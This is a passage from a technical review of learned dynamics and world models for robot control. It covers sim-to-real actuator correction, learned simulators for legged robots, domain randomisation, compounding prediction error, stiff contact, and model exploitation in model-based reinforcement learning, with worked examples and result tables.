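Another way to avoid the starting-state problem is to ignore the order of events. *Simulator Adaptation for Sim-to-Real Learning of Legged Locomotion via Proprioceptive Distribution Matching* (Dao and Fern, 2026) compares the real and simulated distributions of joint positions, velocities and commands. For each quantity, it sorts the real and simulated values and averages the gaps between them. If the real velocities are 1, 2 and 3 rad/s and the simulated ones are 3.5, 1.5 and 2.5, the sorted values differ by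 0.5 each, whatever order they occurred in. With less than five minutes of hardware data, a learned torque correction substantially reduced how far a real legged robot drifted off course. A drawback is that two simulators with different timing can produce the same distributions.

*NeuralActuator* (Dou, Onyemelukwe and colleagues, 2026) also trains its network on recorded positions, using arms that cost as little as about $500. Where the robot reports the motor's temperature and supply voltage, the network takes them as inputs too, so it does not have to infer from the motion that a motor has warmed up.

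### Learning the contact forces as well

An actuator network still relies on the simulator's contact model. Levy, Westenbroek and Fridovich-Keil (2024), in *Learning to Walk from Three Minutes of Real-World Data*, keep the robot's known masses and geometry but learn the forces from the ground:

M(q) q'' + C(q, q') q' + g(q) = B τ + τ_e

The left-hand side is the usual rigid-body equation, and B distributes the motor torques to the joints. An ensemble of networks predicts τ_e, the combined contact forces and friction losses, from the last few measurements.

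A Unitree Go1 quadruped started with an untrained policy. In each of 18 rounds, the robot walked for 1,000 time steps before the computer updated first the model and then the policy. Predicted rollouts started from recorded states and lasted at most 20 steps, or 0.2 s, which limited how much errors could build up. After a total of three minutes of real walking, the robot averaged 0.98 m/s on hard ground and 0.53 m/s on memory foam.

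Besides the known mechanics, training had help from a built-in stepping pattern and a motion-capture system. The policy adjusted the pattern instead of learning one from scratch, and the motion-capture system measured the robot's velocity. The three-minute result therefore applies to a robot that starts with a rough stepping pattern and is trained in a well-equipped laboratory.

### Replacing the whole simulator

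Researchers trained policies inside fully learned models long before they could do so for a humanoid. PILCO (Deisenroth and Rasmussen, 2011) learned a Gaussian process model, used it to predict a distribution of future states under the current policy, and adjusted the policy to lower the expected cost. It needed very little data but scaled poorly to robots with many state variables.

DayDreamer, by Wu, Escontrela and colleagues, applied the latent-state model Dreamer to physical robots. The robot collected data while a computer trained the model and improved the policy on rollouts generated by the model. A quadruped learned to walk this way in about an hour, without a simulator.

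Li, Krause and Hutter (2025), in *Robotic World Model*, use a recurrent network that predicts sensor readings directly. The method works as follows:

1. The network reads the last 32 measurements and commands, which cover 0.64 s. For the quadruped ANYmal D, each measurement contains 45 numbers: the body's velocity and rotation rate, the direction of gravity, and the position, velocity and torque of 12 joints.
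2. It predicts the next measurement and which feet and knees touch the ground.
3. It adds its own prediction to the history and repeats the process for eight steps. Training minimises the average error over all eight.
4. To train the policy, 4,096 copies of the model start from recorded states. Each copy runs for 100 steps, or two seconds, with the policy choosing the commands.
5. A standard reinforcement learning algorithm, PPO, calculates rewards from the predictions and updates the policy.
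6. The updated policy collects new data, the model trains on it, and the cycle repeats.

Step 3 matters because the policy will encounter predicted states rather than measured ones. A model trained only on measured histories doesn't learn to handle its own small errors. Training on one-step predictions is faster because all the steps can be processed in parallel, but Li and colleagues found that it gave much worse rollouts. A Dreamer-style network came close to their network's accuracy once it was also trained on its own predictions, so the training procedure seems to matter more than the type of network.

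Policies trained in the model controlled a real ANYmal D and a real Unitree G1 without further training, and kept their balance after unexpected impacts. Li and colleagues compared the method with ordinary PPO in a physics simulator:

| | Learned model | Physics simulator |
|---|---|---|
| Simulator transitions used | 6 million | 250 million |
| Training time | 50 min for the model, 5 min for the policy | 10 min |
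| Tracking reward | 0.90 ± 0.04 | 0.90 ± 0.03 |

The 6 million transitions came from a physics simulator, not from the robots. The hardware tests therefore show that a policy trained inside a neural network can work on a real robot, but not that the network is more accurate than the simulator it learned from. Recording that many transitions on a real robot would take about 33 hours. Li and colleagues acknowledge that well-tuned training in a good simulator still performs better.

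The full cycle was not run on hardware because policies exploited small errors in the model and then failed while collecting new data, more than 20 times in an average training run. Independent researchers have since audited the method, as discussed below.

A network trained on simulated data can still be worthwhile when the physics simulator is very slow. Zhang and Negrut (2026), in *Learning the Right Abstraction*, modelled off-road vehicles whose detailed simulation can run several times slower than real time when it includes deformable soil or tracks. Their networks keep only the variables that the task needs, such as wheel speeds and tyre loads, and calculate the rest from geometry. Many copies running together on a graphics processor advance simulated time about 10,000 times faster than a single run of the detailed simulator.

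Back in the detailed simulator, the policies drove a tracked vehicle to all 100 of its goals and moved its mounted arm to 97 of 100. Zhang and Negrut did not test the policies on real vehicles.

### Training from recorded data only

If a robot cannot safely try out half-trained policies, the model has to learn from a fixed set of recordings. The policy can then drift into situations the recordings never covered, where the model may predict a high reward for a motion that would make the robot fall.

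Li, Krause and Hutter (2025), in *Offline Robotic World Model*, added an ensemble to their model to detect this. The method appears under the name RWM-U in its later version, *Uncertainty-Aware Robotic World Model Makes Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Work*. Five small networks share one recurrent network and each predicts the next measurement. Their variance u measures how much they disagree, and training uses the reduced reward

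r̃ = r − λ u

Suppose one motion has a predicted reward of 1.0 and a disagreement of 0.5, while a more familiar motion has a predicted reward of 0.8 and a disagreement of 0.05. Without the penalty, training favors the unfamiliar motion. Subtracting λ times the disagreement, with λ = 1, changes the scores to 0.5 and 0.75, so training favors the familiar motion.

The penalty weight λ needs careful tuning. In tests with ANYmal D, policies trained with λ at 0.5 or less earned high rewards inside the model but collided or failed to walk outside it. A value of 1 worked, but at 2 or more the robot often stood still. Because the five networks share their recurrent part, they can share its errors, which the penalty does not detect.

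For the hardware experiment, ANYmal D walked inside a virtual fence for about an hour, following random velocity commands, and recorded 180,000 transitions. Li and colleagues show a video of the robot walking under the resulting policy but give no measurements of the policy's performance.

They also report that real recordings alone were not enough for fully stable training. The reward calculation depends on when the feet touch the ground, which the recordings did not show, and adding simulator data with contact labels helped. The experiment is a step towards training without a physics simulator, but the recordings came from a policy that already walked well, so it doesn't show how a robot could learn its first gait that way.

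### Training across many physics models

The main alternative is *domain randomisation*, which keeps the physics simulator but does not look for one correct set of parameters. Each simulated robot gets its own mass, friction, motor strength and so on, drawn at random from ranges that the engineer chooses. If ξ stands for these parameters, training looks for the policy π that maximises

E_ξ [ total reward of π on a robot with parameters ξ ]

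where E_ξ is the average over the ranges. This needs no recordings from the real robot and works with existing fast simulators. If the real robot resembles some of the simulated ones, the policy has already practised on something similar.

Training one policy for a range of possible dynamics makes it cautious. Suppose the single-joint arm must hold an unknown load of between 1 and 3 kg horizontally. Gravity then requires between 4.9 and 14.7 N·m. A policy that cannot tell the loads apart does best to supply about 9.8 N·m and let feedback correct the difference. With a feedback gain K of 50 N·m per radian, the arm misses the target by up to 5.6 degrees. A policy trained for the true load would have no error at rest.

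A policy with memory can do better, because it can infer the load from how the arm has just moved. *Rapid motor adaptation* (RMA) trains an extra network to do this. But Dao and Fern point out that the policy itself stays fixed, so it can handle only the range of dynamics it was trained on. Widening that range makes training slower and can make the robot move more cautiously. Randomisation also cannot remove a structural error. For example, changing a friction coefficient cannot add a missing delay.

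In *KlaskTron*, Ramachandran, Schulz and colleagues (2026) trained policies for a robot that plays a fast tabletop game by moving a magnet under the board. Policies trained with idealised motors and domain randomisation failed immediately on the hardware. The team then recorded 12.5 minutes of motion and trained a small network to predict the motor's next velocity from the last ten time steps. Policies trained with this network worked on the real robot even without randomisation.

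The comparison shows that randomising around the wrong motor model can fail, but not that randomisation would fail with a physics model that included motor delay and friction. The two approaches can also be combined. Fey and colleagues stopped randomising the humanoid's own parameters once they had a learned correction, but they kept varying the ground and pushing the simulated robot, because recordings of one robot can't be used to predict which floor it will walk on next.

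### Adapting the simulator to a changed robot

Domain randomisation has to prepare the policy for a change before it happens. In *Beyond Domain Randomization*, Dai, Yang and colleagues (November 2026) described a method that adapts a learned model after the change and then retrains the policy inside it. They tested the method on TRON 1, a robot with two legs and pointed feet that weighs about 19 kg. The tests used a 15 kg load on the robot's torso, about 80% of its own weight, and an oil-covered plastic sheet underfoot.

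The method has four stages:

1. Train a policy and a dynamics model together in a physics simulator, with payloads of −1 to 3 kg and friction coefficients of 0.4 to 1.2.
2. Run 20 different versions of the policy on the real robot under the new condition and record about 30 minutes of motion.
3. Retrain the part of the model that predicts the robot's sensor readings. The part that predicts quantities the robot cannot measure, such as its forward speed, stays fixed.
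4. Continue training the policy inside the adapted model, with a penalty where an ensemble disagrees.

The 20 versions make the recordings more varied. When Dai and colleagues trained a model on data from a single policy, it predicted that another policy would walk steadily, but that policy collapsed at once. In a simulated test using the same amount of data each time, the final policy scored 0.15 with data from one policy, 0.42 with data from 50 and 0.90 with data from 320.

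They compared five methods in a second physics simulator, which stood in for the real robot. The table gives the share of ten-second segments that the robot completed without failing:

| Method | 15 kg load | Slippery floor |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow randomisation (the ranges in stage 1) | 3% | 54% |
| Wide randomisation (up to 20 kg, friction down to 0.05) | 0% | 0% |
| RMA with the wide ranges | 70% | 95% |
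| Physics simulator with fitted load and friction | 96% | 0% |
| Adapted learned model | 97% | 99% |

The policy trained with wide randomisation scored zeros under the load because it walked on its knees, an example of excessive caution. This kept the robot stable, but Dai and colleagues counted it as a failure because the task was to walk upright.

The fitted simulator nearly matched the learned model under the load, which a rigid-body model can represent with a single extra mass. On the slippery floor, the fitted friction coefficient was 0.89 instead of the true 0.25, and the resulting policy failed. RMA was almost as good as the learned model there. Only the learned model's policy did well in both conditions. It also used the least power, 25% less than the fitted simulator's policy under the load.

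On the real robot, the adapted policy succeeded in four of five trials with the load and all five on the oiled floor. The original policy, trained with narrow randomisation, failed every time. These are large differences, but the hardware tests did not include RMA, wide randomisation or the fitted simulator, so the method was compared with the strongest alternatives only in simulation. RMA also adapts while the robot walks, whereas this method needs half an hour of recordings and a new round of training for each condition. Collecting that data with an overloaded robot is also risky.

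The policy's success also depended on the length of the imagined rollouts. In simulation on the slippery floor, it succeeded in 87% of trials after training on 10-step rollouts, 94% with 100-step rollouts, and 13% with 1,000-step rollouts. Dai and colleagues attribute the drop at 1,000 steps to accumulated model errors.

### Large video models as simulators

A robot that folds a towel or tidies a table needs a simulator that includes the towel and the table, but engineers rarely have a physical model of every object. A *video world model* predicts future camera images from the current image and the robot's planned actions, sometimes guided by a written instruction. Training on large video collections gives it general knowledge of how scenes change. *World Model for Robot Learning* (Hou, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes how researchers use these models to test candidate actions, generate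 extra training data and improve policies through reinforcement learning.

Predicting images takes much more computation than predicting joint readings. A colour image of 256 by 256 pixels contains 196,608 numbers, over 4,000 times as many as one ANYmal measurement in the Robotic World Model. That method uses about 410,000 imagined steps for each policy update, which would take more than an hour to generate one after another if a video model needed 10 ms per image. Compressing the images and running copies in parallel can reduce the time, but a video model is still better suited to refining a working policy than to training one from scratch.

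A convincing video can also be wrong about what the robot's action would do. If the video shows a gripper closing beside a cup and the cup rising anyway, the policy may learn a grasp that fails. Lu, Zhai and colleagues point out in their September 2026 survey, *World-Action Models for Robot Learning and Control*, that researchers often test image quality, planning and real-robot performance separately. Better video scores therefore do not establish that a policy will do better on a real robot. The most relevant comparison would be to train the same manipulation policy with and without the video model, using equal amounts of robot data, and count successes on the real task.

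## Why do learned predictions drift over time and fail at contact?

The robot's own dynamics largely determine whether an early error in a rollout grows or dies out. Contact is a separate problem because a one-millimetre position error can become a velocity error of metres per second within one step.

### The compounding-error bound

Let f be the true one-step dynamics and f̂ the model. Start both from the same measured state, give them the same commands, and write E_n for the distance between the predicted state x̂_n and the true state x_n after n steps. Suppose the model's one-step error is at most ε at every state the robot visits. Suppose also that if two inputs to the model are a distance d apart, its two predictions are at most L d apart. Then

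E_{n+1} ≤ |f̂(x̂_n) − f̂(x_n)| + |f̂(x_n) − f(x_n)| ≤ L E_n + ε

The first term is old error that the model passes on, and the second is new error. Since E_0 is zero, E_1 is at most ε, E_2 is at most ε + Lε, and in general

E_n ≤ ε (1 + L + … + L^(n−1)) = ε (L^n − 1) / (L − 1)

If L is exactly 1, the sum is nε. With ε = 0.01 and 50 steps, L = 1.1 allows an error of about 11.6, L = 1 allows 0.5, and L = 0.9 allows about 0.1. In the last case, a longer rollout barely raises this limit, because the sum cannot exceed ε / (1 − L).

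Prediction errors for the single-joint arm can grow or shrink, depending on where the arm starts. If it is balanced upright with no feedback, an error of 0.1 degrees in the starting angle grows to about 3.6 degrees after one second, even in a perfect model. If the arm hangs down, the same error becomes a small oscillation that slowly dies away.

The bound is often far too high because it uses the worst case at every step. For the hanging arm, with a step of 0.01 s, angles in radians and velocities in radians per second, L is about 1.095, so the bound allows a single error to grow 94-fold in 50 steps. The actual error grows at most about fourfold, as the swing turns an angle error into a velocity error, and then shrinks. Errors can also partly cancel. If L is 1 and the one-step errors are independent with a typical size of 0.01, the typical error after 50 steps is about 0.07, compared with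 0.5 if they all added up.

Feedback also changes L. The upright arm's commands were fixed in advance, as in an MPC plan. If a stabilising policy instead chooses each command from the current state, it drives the real and modelled arms towards the same target, so the difference between them shrinks.

### Which factors matter most

Lambert, Pister and Calandra (2022), in *Investigating Compounding Prediction Errors in Learned Dynamics Models*, varied the plant, the data and the model to find out what makes prediction errors grow. Their simplest plant was linear, with three state variables and a number ρ that sets its stability. Disturbances die out if |ρ| is below 1 and grow without limit if it is above 1. They also simulated a cart balancing a pole, a reaching arm and a quadrotor, and used recordings from two real robots, a 27 g Crazyflie quadrotor and a Unitree A1 quadruped. The models included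 single networks and ensembles, some predicting the next state and others the change in state. The baselines were a linear model and a model that always predicts zero.

The plant's dynamics had the strongest effect. When ρ was well inside the stable range, the error soon leveled off instead of multiplying at every step. As ρ approached 1, accuracy fell quickly, and above 1 the errors became too large to plot. Random noise in the plant raised the error but did not make it grow faster. Increasing the number of state variables from 3 to as many as 81 did not make it grow faster either, once the researchers had limited the size of the entries in the dynamics matrix. The type of network mattered less, and the best type differed from robot to robot.

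Lambert and colleagues note that the prediction error usually levels off only after the predictions have become useless for control. A model that always predicts zero was a strong baseline on the stable plants, as expected, since such plants stay near zero. The linear experiments were also unusually hard because the effect of the commands changed at random from one trajectory to the next, so no model could learn it. Removing the commands cut the error about 100-fold. The level at which the error settled in the original test is therefore weak evidence of how accurate a network could be on a robot whose motors respond consistently.

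On the Crazyflie, models trained on recordings with a lower control rate predicted more accurately, even though the same number of steps covered more time. One possible remedy is therefore to cover the same period in fewer, longer steps.

### Training on longer predictions

An engineer can train a model for long predictions in two ways. Training with a *multi-step loss* keeps the one-step model but feeds its predictions back in as inputs during training and penalises the error at every step. *Direct multi-step prediction* fits a separate predictor for each future time, so no prediction becomes an input to another.

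Somalwar, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Efficiency of Single- and Multi-step Models for Forecasting and Control*, compared one-step training with a multi-step loss and with direct prediction on stable linear systems. When the model receives the full state and there is plenty of data, one-step training gives the lowest error even for long predictions, followed by the multi-step loss and then direct prediction. One reason is that random disturbances accumulate over each recording, which makes the later states noisier training targets.

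Direct prediction also has many more parameters to fit. A linear one-step model of the arm has six, while a linear direct predictor for the next 50 steps has 5,200 if every output can depend on the starting state and all 50 commands.

Predicting a later state directly works better than rolling out a one-step model when the model lacks part of the state. Suppose the arm hangs down, small random pushes keep it swinging, and the model receives only its angle. The angle barely changes over 0.01 s, so the best one-step model multiplies it by 0.999. After 71 steps, this model predicts 93% of the original angle, on the same side. But 0.71 s is half of a full back-and-forth swing, so the arm is probably on the other side. A direct predictor trained for that horizon learns to multiply the angle by −0.87. More data cannot fix the one-step model, because its error comes from the missing velocity. Training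 it with a multi-step loss reduces the error, but the model still has to multiply by the same number at every step.

Somalwar and colleagues report that similar trade-offs persist in closed-loop control. With full measurements, the model trained on one-step errors often gave a lower control cost than the one trained with a multi-step loss. Li and colleagues found that training ANYmal's model on eight-step rollouts helped. The two findings are compatible because the theory covers linear models that use only the latest measurement, whereas ANYmal's dynamics are nonlinear and its sensors do not measure everything that affects its motion.

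### Starting short rollouts from real states

*Model-based policy optimization* (MBPO), which Janner and colleagues introduced in 2019, limits how far errors can build up. It picks a state the robot has visited, rolls the model out for a few steps with the current policy, and adds the predicted transitions to the policy's training data. It then repeats this from another recorded state. With ε = 0.01 and L = 1.1, the error bound is 0.06 after five steps and 11.6 after 50. The survey *World Models* (2026) describes these branched rollouts as a way to avoid long-horizon errors while greatly reducing the data a policy needs.

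A short rollout ends before many consequences of an action appear, so the algorithm needs a learned estimate of the reward still to come, and that estimate also has errors. Lambert and colleagues criticise MBPO for giving up much of what a model could contribute by predicting further ahead.

The best rollout length depends on the robot and the model. For example, the slippery-floor policy of Dai and colleagues still worked well with 100-step rollouts. MPC can't shorten its rollouts as freely, as the swing-up with a weak motor showed.

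### Taking longer steps

A *hierarchical model* combines a slow model that predicts far ahead in a few large steps with a fast one that fills in the details. *Hierarchical Planning with Latent World Models* (2026) tested this approach, called HWM, on a real Franka arm with a gripper.

The slow and fast models both predict compressed camera images. A third network summarises a sequence of arm commands as four numbers, from which the slow model predicts the compressed image at the end of the sequence. The planner searches over these summaries for a route to a goal image. The first predicted image on the route becomes the target for a second search, which uses the fast model to find individual commands. The robot executes the start of that plan and then replans at both levels.

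On held-out recordings, the fast model was more accurate up to one second ahead, but the slow model was better beyond 1.5 seconds. The fast model took up to 16 steps to predict two seconds ahead, while the slow model took one.

The difference in control was much larger. Given a single image of the goal, HWM picked up and placed a cup in 70% of trials and a box in 60%, with 50 trials per object. The fast model alone never succeeded with either object. On opening and closing drawers, HWM succeeded in 70% of trials and the fast model alone in 30%.

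Less drift only partly explains why the hierarchy helps on hardware. To pick up a cup, the arm has to make movements that take it further from the goal image, and a planner with a short horizon avoids them even if its predictions are right. The hardware results therefore do not show how much of the improvement comes from better prediction and how much from better search.

Other tests of hierarchical models have had mixed results, mostly on Push-T, a simulated task in which the controller pushes a T-shaped block to a target position:

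- *Mind the Gap* (2026) added a slow model to an existing fast one without retraining the fast one. This was not enough to improve long-horizon control.
- *H-JEPA* (2026) found that deeper hierarchies often helped. On Push-T, however, a two-level model matched or beat a single-level planner, while a three-level model did poorly even with the most computation.
- Zhou, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Hierarchical World Models with Implicit Dynamics*, generate reachable future states instead of summarising commands. From camera images, with the goal 75 steps away, their planner succeeded in 50% of trials and HWM in 14%.

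HWM's own paper reports 61% on a 75-step Push-T test, so the comparison by Zhou and colleagues probably depends heavily on the setup. They tested their method only in simulated pushing and navigation, so their results are weaker evidence about robot control than the Franka experiments.

According to *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026), no known remedy eliminates compounding error, which is especially severe in tasks that involve a lot of contact.

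### A mass meeting a stiff floor

Suppose a mass falls at 2 m/s onto a floor that acts like a spring without damping. Let k be the floor's stiffness divided by the mass. If gravity is negligible during the brief contact, the velocity is

v(t) = −2 cos(√k t)

from first touch until the mass leaves the floor π/√k seconds later. Now suppose a model has the right equation but places the mass 1 mm too high. The predicted impact comes 0.5 ms late. While the velocity is changing, the prediction can be wrong by up to about √k times the height error, or somewhat less for very stiff floors:

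| Duration of contact | k (per second squared) | Largest velocity error |
|---|---|---|
| 314 ms | 100 | 0.01 m/s |
| 63 ms | 2,500 | 0.05 m/s |
| 1 ms | 9.9 million | 2.8 m/s |

For this mass, the large error lasts only until both the real and the predicted bounce have finished. For a tumbling cube, the error can be permanent. If a corner hits the floor with the centre of mass slightly to its left, the cube tips left, but a tiny rotation beforehand would have made it tip right. Contact can also erase errors. If the floor stops the mass without a bounce, two slightly different falls end in the same state. A single value of L therefore describes such a plant badly.

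The jump in velocity at impact also causes errors during training. Suppose the floor stops the mass instantly, and the measured height is too noisy to show whether the impact will come before or after the next sample. Among recordings with similar measurements, the next velocity is then −2 m/s in half and zero in the other half. The prediction with the lowest squared error is −1 m/s, which never occurs. In a rollout, the predicted mass keeps sinking at 1 m/s and passes through the floor. No training recording contains a mass below the floor, so the model's next prediction is an extrapolation.

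Even without noise, a network trained in the usual way tends to connect the samples on either side of a jump with a smooth curve. More samples near the jump make the curve steeper, but robots collect few of them because they spend little time at the instant of impact.

### How much stiffness costs

Parmar, Halm and Posa (2021), in *Fundamental Challenges in Deep Learning for Stiff Contact Dynamics*, isolated the effect of contact stiffness by changing only the stiffness. They simulated tosses of a 10 cm cube in MuJoCo, added measurement noise of about 1 mm and 1 degree, and trained recurrent networks on 50 to 5,000 tosses. They tuned the training settings separately for each stiffness.

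The last column below shows the exact simulator's error when it starts from the noisy measurements, averaged over a rollout of about a third of a second. This error indicates how much of the motion the noise makes unpredictable.

| Setting | k | Deepest penetration | Exact simulator's position error (% of cube width) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soft | 100 | 40 mm | 2.9 |
| Medium | 300 | 26 mm | 3.6 |
| Hard | 2,500 | 12 mm | 4.3 |

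The learned models' rollout errors were at least ten times the exact simulator's, so noise in the starting state explains only a small part of them. Even with 100 times as much data, networks trained on 5,000 tosses of the hard cube predicted motion worse than networks trained on 50 tosses of the soft one. Increasing the training set from 50 to 5,000 tosses shrank the gap between training and test error more than 100-fold for the soft and medium cubes, but less than tenfold for the hard one.

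All three settings are softer than most real contacts. The hard cube sank 12 mm into the floor, while a real rigid object often deforms too little to see. Since the hard setting is close to MuJoCo's default, a learning method that works in a standard MuJoCo benchmark may do worse on hardware.

Parmar and colleagues also explain why a multi-step loss does not easily solve this problem. Longer rollouts make the optimisation stiffer, and the difficulty can grow exponentially with the number of steps. A small change in the network's weights can move a predicted impact to a different time step and abruptly change the rest of the rollout.

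### Learning the gap instead of the jump

When a cube lands, its velocity jumps, but the gap between the cube and the floor closes gradually. *ContactNets* (Pfrommer, Halm and Posa, 2020) uses this difference by learning the gap as a function of the cube's position and orientation, along with the friction at each contact. A standard contact solver then calculates the impulses from the learned functions, so the jump in velocity comes from the contact laws described earlier.

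Training does not need force sensors. The cube's inertia and weight are known, so the change in its velocity between two measurements gives the total contact impulse. For each recorded step, the computer looks for individual contact impulses that explain the total, with penalties for four kinds of mismatch:

- The impulses do not add up to the measured total.
- An impulse acts across an open gap.
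- The resulting motion passes through a surface.
- Friction does not oppose the sliding motion.

This search is a convex problem because the recording already contains the resulting motion. Training then adjusts the gap and friction functions to reduce the remaining penalty.

In one dimension, suppose a mass comes to rest at height z after its velocity changes by F because of contact. The model has to learn the floor's height h. If λ is the candidate impulse, the penalty is

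min over λ ≥ 0 of (z − h)² λ² + (F − λ)² = F² a / (1 + a), where a = (z − h)²

This loss falls smoothly to zero as h approaches z, so gradient descent can find the floor. An ordinary squared prediction error would jump at the value of h where the model starts to predict an impact, and its slope on either side would not show the size of that jump.

ContactNets was tested on 570 real tosses of a 10 cm acrylic cube and compared with a baseline network that also had the cube's inertia and weight but learned the contact impulses directly. With 32 training tosses, ContactNets predicted position at least as accurately as the baseline did with 256, and it predicted rotation more accurately. In the baseline's predictions, the cube sank into the table by more than 20% of its width on average, and more training data did not noticeably help. In the predictions of the ContactNets version that learned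 the positions of the cube's corners, it sank by just under 2%.

That version was tested on a favourable case, because a cube touches a flat table at its corners. It also started from a rough guess of the corner positions. When Pfrommer and colleagues tried to learn the gap with a network alone, training was difficult, partly because the network could start out predicting a ceiling above the cube instead of a floor below it. The method also assumes that objects are rigid and do not bounce, which excludes a rubber foot or a ball.

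### Can a general network learn contact after all?

In *Graph network simulators can learn discontinuous, rigid contact dynamics*, Allen, Lopez Guevara and colleagues (2023) trained a *graph network*, which represents objects as connected points and calculates how neighbouring points affect each other. After training on only 8 to 16 trajectories, the network predicted real cube tosses more accurately than highly engineered simulators. The researchers conclude that rigid contact poses no fundamental challenge to deep networks with a suitable architecture, contrary to the view that networks need a built-in contact solver.

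This is strong evidence that learning contact dynamics is not impossible in general, but it does not overturn the stiffness experiments. Parmar and colleagues gave their networks the cube's state as one list of numbers, so the networks had to learn from the data which corner was near the floor. A graph network can apply the same local rule at every corner, so it can learn much more from a few tosses.

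Recent work has mostly kept some explicit geometry. *TwinTrack* (2025), a system for tracking unknown objects through contact, learns corrections to the object's shape inside a simulator. It searches by sampling because the derivatives of contact are often discontinuous.

*FlashNeRD*, published in October 2026, keeps the simulator's collision detection and replaces its calculation of the robot's motion with a network. Its dynamics model runs up to 55 times faster than an optimised version of its predecessor, NeRD, and is more accurate over long rollouts. Training a walking policy for ANYmal took 34 seconds, 3.8 times faster than in the original simulator. A planner using FlashNeRD got the robot onto all six platforms, compared with one using NeRD, which allows contact only at points chosen in advance. But the network learns from a simulator, so it does not correct the simulator's errors about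 real contacts.

Huang, Luo and colleagues (*Few-Shot Neural Differentiable Simulator*, 2026) first used real data to reduce those errors. They recorded three collisions between two cubes, each about 20 frames long, and fitted MuJoCo's contact settings to them. This lowered a combined position and rotation error on 14 new collisions from 1.14 to 0.73. They then generated 3,000 collisions in the fitted simulator and trained a graph network on them. The network matched the real motion better than Brax, a simulator that provides derivatives, and about as well as MuJoCo. Its main advantage over the fitted MuJoCo was usable derivatives, which let an optimiser find the push that would leave a cube on a target.

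Touch sensors can supply information that a camera or joint sensor misses. *Contact-Aware Neural Dynamics* (2026) starts from a standard simulator's prediction and learns a correction from a robot hand's tactile measurements. The correction improved the predicted states, and the paper also uses the corrected model to refine policies trained in the original simulator. However, the sensors detect contact with the hand, so they provide only indirect evidence when a held object hits something else.

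## Why can a model that predicts well still produce a bad controller?

A low average prediction error on recorded motions does not rule out three problems that can arise when a controller uses the model to create new motions. The controller may reach states outside the recorded data (distribution shift), favour actions whose results the model predicts to be better than they are (model exploitation), or depend on accurate predictions in a few states that barely affect the average error (objective mismatch).

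### Leaving the recorded states

*Distribution shift* is a difference between the states and commands in the training data and those that occur when the controller runs. Training a policy tends to cause it, because training is meant to change how the robot behaves. If the recordings show a quadruped trotting upright, a model can predict the trot very accurately and still have no basis for predicting a stumble.

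In *MOReL*, Kidambi, Netrapalli and colleagues (2020) learned models of four simulated robots from fixed recordings and trained policies inside them without any safeguard. The policies initially did about as well as those from earlier methods that used no model, but on three of the four robots, performance could drop quickly after a few hundred updates. Each update can take the policy further from the one that made the recordings.

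A robot that keeps collecting data can partly correct its model's errors, because a failed attempt provides data on what the model got wrong. *MOPO* (Yu, Thomas and colleagues, 2020) points out that a model trained on a fixed data set can't be corrected this way.

### Selecting favourable errors

*Model exploitation* happens when an optimiser chooses actions that look good only because the model is wrong about them. It can happen even if the model's errors average zero. Suppose an MPC controller compares 1,000 equally good plans, and the predicted value of each has an independent, normally distributed error with a mean of zero. The controller picks the plan with the highest predicted value, which is the one with the largest error. On average, that plan is overrated by about 3.2 standard deviations. The average overestimate grows with the number of plans compared, from about 2.5 standard deviations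 for 100 plans to 4.9 for a million.

If the plans differ in quality, searching still helps, but less than the model predicts. Suppose the true values and the errors each have a standard deviation of 1. The chosen plan looks 4.6 better than average but is only 2.3 better. With an exact model, the controller would have found a plan 3.2 better than average.

The model usually makes similar errors on similar plans, so 1,000 plans rarely give 1,000 independent chances to be wrong. MPC also limits the effect of these errors by replanning at every control step. Reinforcement learning is more vulnerable to them because it can try millions of actions and train the policy to return to any state that the model overrates. For this reason, when Li and colleagues trained policies in the Robotic World Model, the predicted rewards were initially higher than the true ones, though the gap narrowed as training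 continued.

### When the average hides the important error

Training a model minimises its prediction error, but the engineer wants a controller that performs well. The difference between these two goals is called *objective mismatch*.

Suppose one model of the single-joint arm is off by 0.1 N·m at every angle. Another is off by 1 N·m near the horizontal and exact everywhere else. If 1% of the test data comes from near the horizontal, both models have a mean squared error of 0.01. But when the controller uses the model to hold the arm horizontal, with K at 50 N·m per radian, the first model leaves an error of 0.11 degrees and the second 1.1 degrees. At angles away from the horizontal, the second model is better.

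In *Objective Mismatch in Model-based Reinforcement Learning*, Lambert, Amos and colleagues (2020) looked for this effect in 1,000 models of a cart balancing a pole and 2,400 models of the half-cheetah. They compared each model's *likelihood*, which is higher when the model assigns more probability to the recorded next states, with the reward that the PETS controller earned using that model. Reward tended to rise with likelihood when likelihood was computed on recordings of expert control, but there was no clear trend when it was computed on data spread across the whole state space.

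One experiment deliberately searched for an accurate model that controlled badly. It started from a cart-pole model that earned a reward of 176, close to the maximum of about 180, and changed only the last layer, which held about 1% of the parameters. The search lowered the reward to 98 while slightly improving the likelihood the model assigned to the data. Ordinary training would not necessarily find such a model, but the result shows that a likelihood test could not reject it.

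One remedy is to give more weight to training samples near a known good trajectory. In the cart-pole task, this helped when data was scarce, but control got worse when all the training data was too close to the trajectory, because the controller strayed into states where the model was inaccurate. The method also requires a good trajectory in advance, which is often what the engineer is trying to find.

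Eysenbach, Khazatsky and colleagues (2021), in *Mismatched No More*, instead train the model and the policy on one shared objective, a lower bound on the expected reward. A classifier learns to distinguish real transitions from predicted ones. The model learns to make predictions that the classifier takes for real, and the policy learns to avoid states where the model's predictions don't look real to the classifier. An algorithm loosely based on this bound performed about as well as earlier model-based methods, and better on some tasks where exploration was hard. *A Unified View on Solving Objective Mismatch in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, a survey by Wei, Lambert and colleagues (2023), groups many such remedies but describes how best to learn a model as an unresolved question.

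### Penalising uncertain predictions

MOPO discourages the policy from exploiting model errors by subtracting λu from the reward, where u is the estimated uncertainty of a prediction and λ sets the strength of the penalty. This is the same penalty described earlier for RWM-U, the version of the Robotic World Model trained on fixed recordings.

To see why this discourages exploitation, suppose 900 of the 1,000 equally good plans are familiar, with prediction errors that have a standard deviation of 0.1, and the other 100 are unfamiliar, with a standard deviation of 1. Without a penalty, the controller will almost certainly choose an unfamiliar plan, overrated by about 2.5. If we subtract three times each plan's standard deviation from its predicted score, the highest score is about −0.5 among unfamiliar plans and 0.02 among familiar ones, so the controller will usually choose a familiar plan.

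The same penalty also rules out good plans. An unfamiliar plan that is truly better than the familiar ones by 2 would typically score −1 and rank below them.

Yu and colleagues prove that, with a large enough penalty, a policy's total reward in the model cannot exceed its total reward on the real plant. The proof uses *discounting*, in which a reward k steps ahead counts γᵏ as much as an immediate one, with γ just below 1. The argument has three steps:

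1. A wrong prediction puts the simulated robot in the wrong next state. The resulting error in the total reward depends on how much more the policy would earn from that state than from the correct one.
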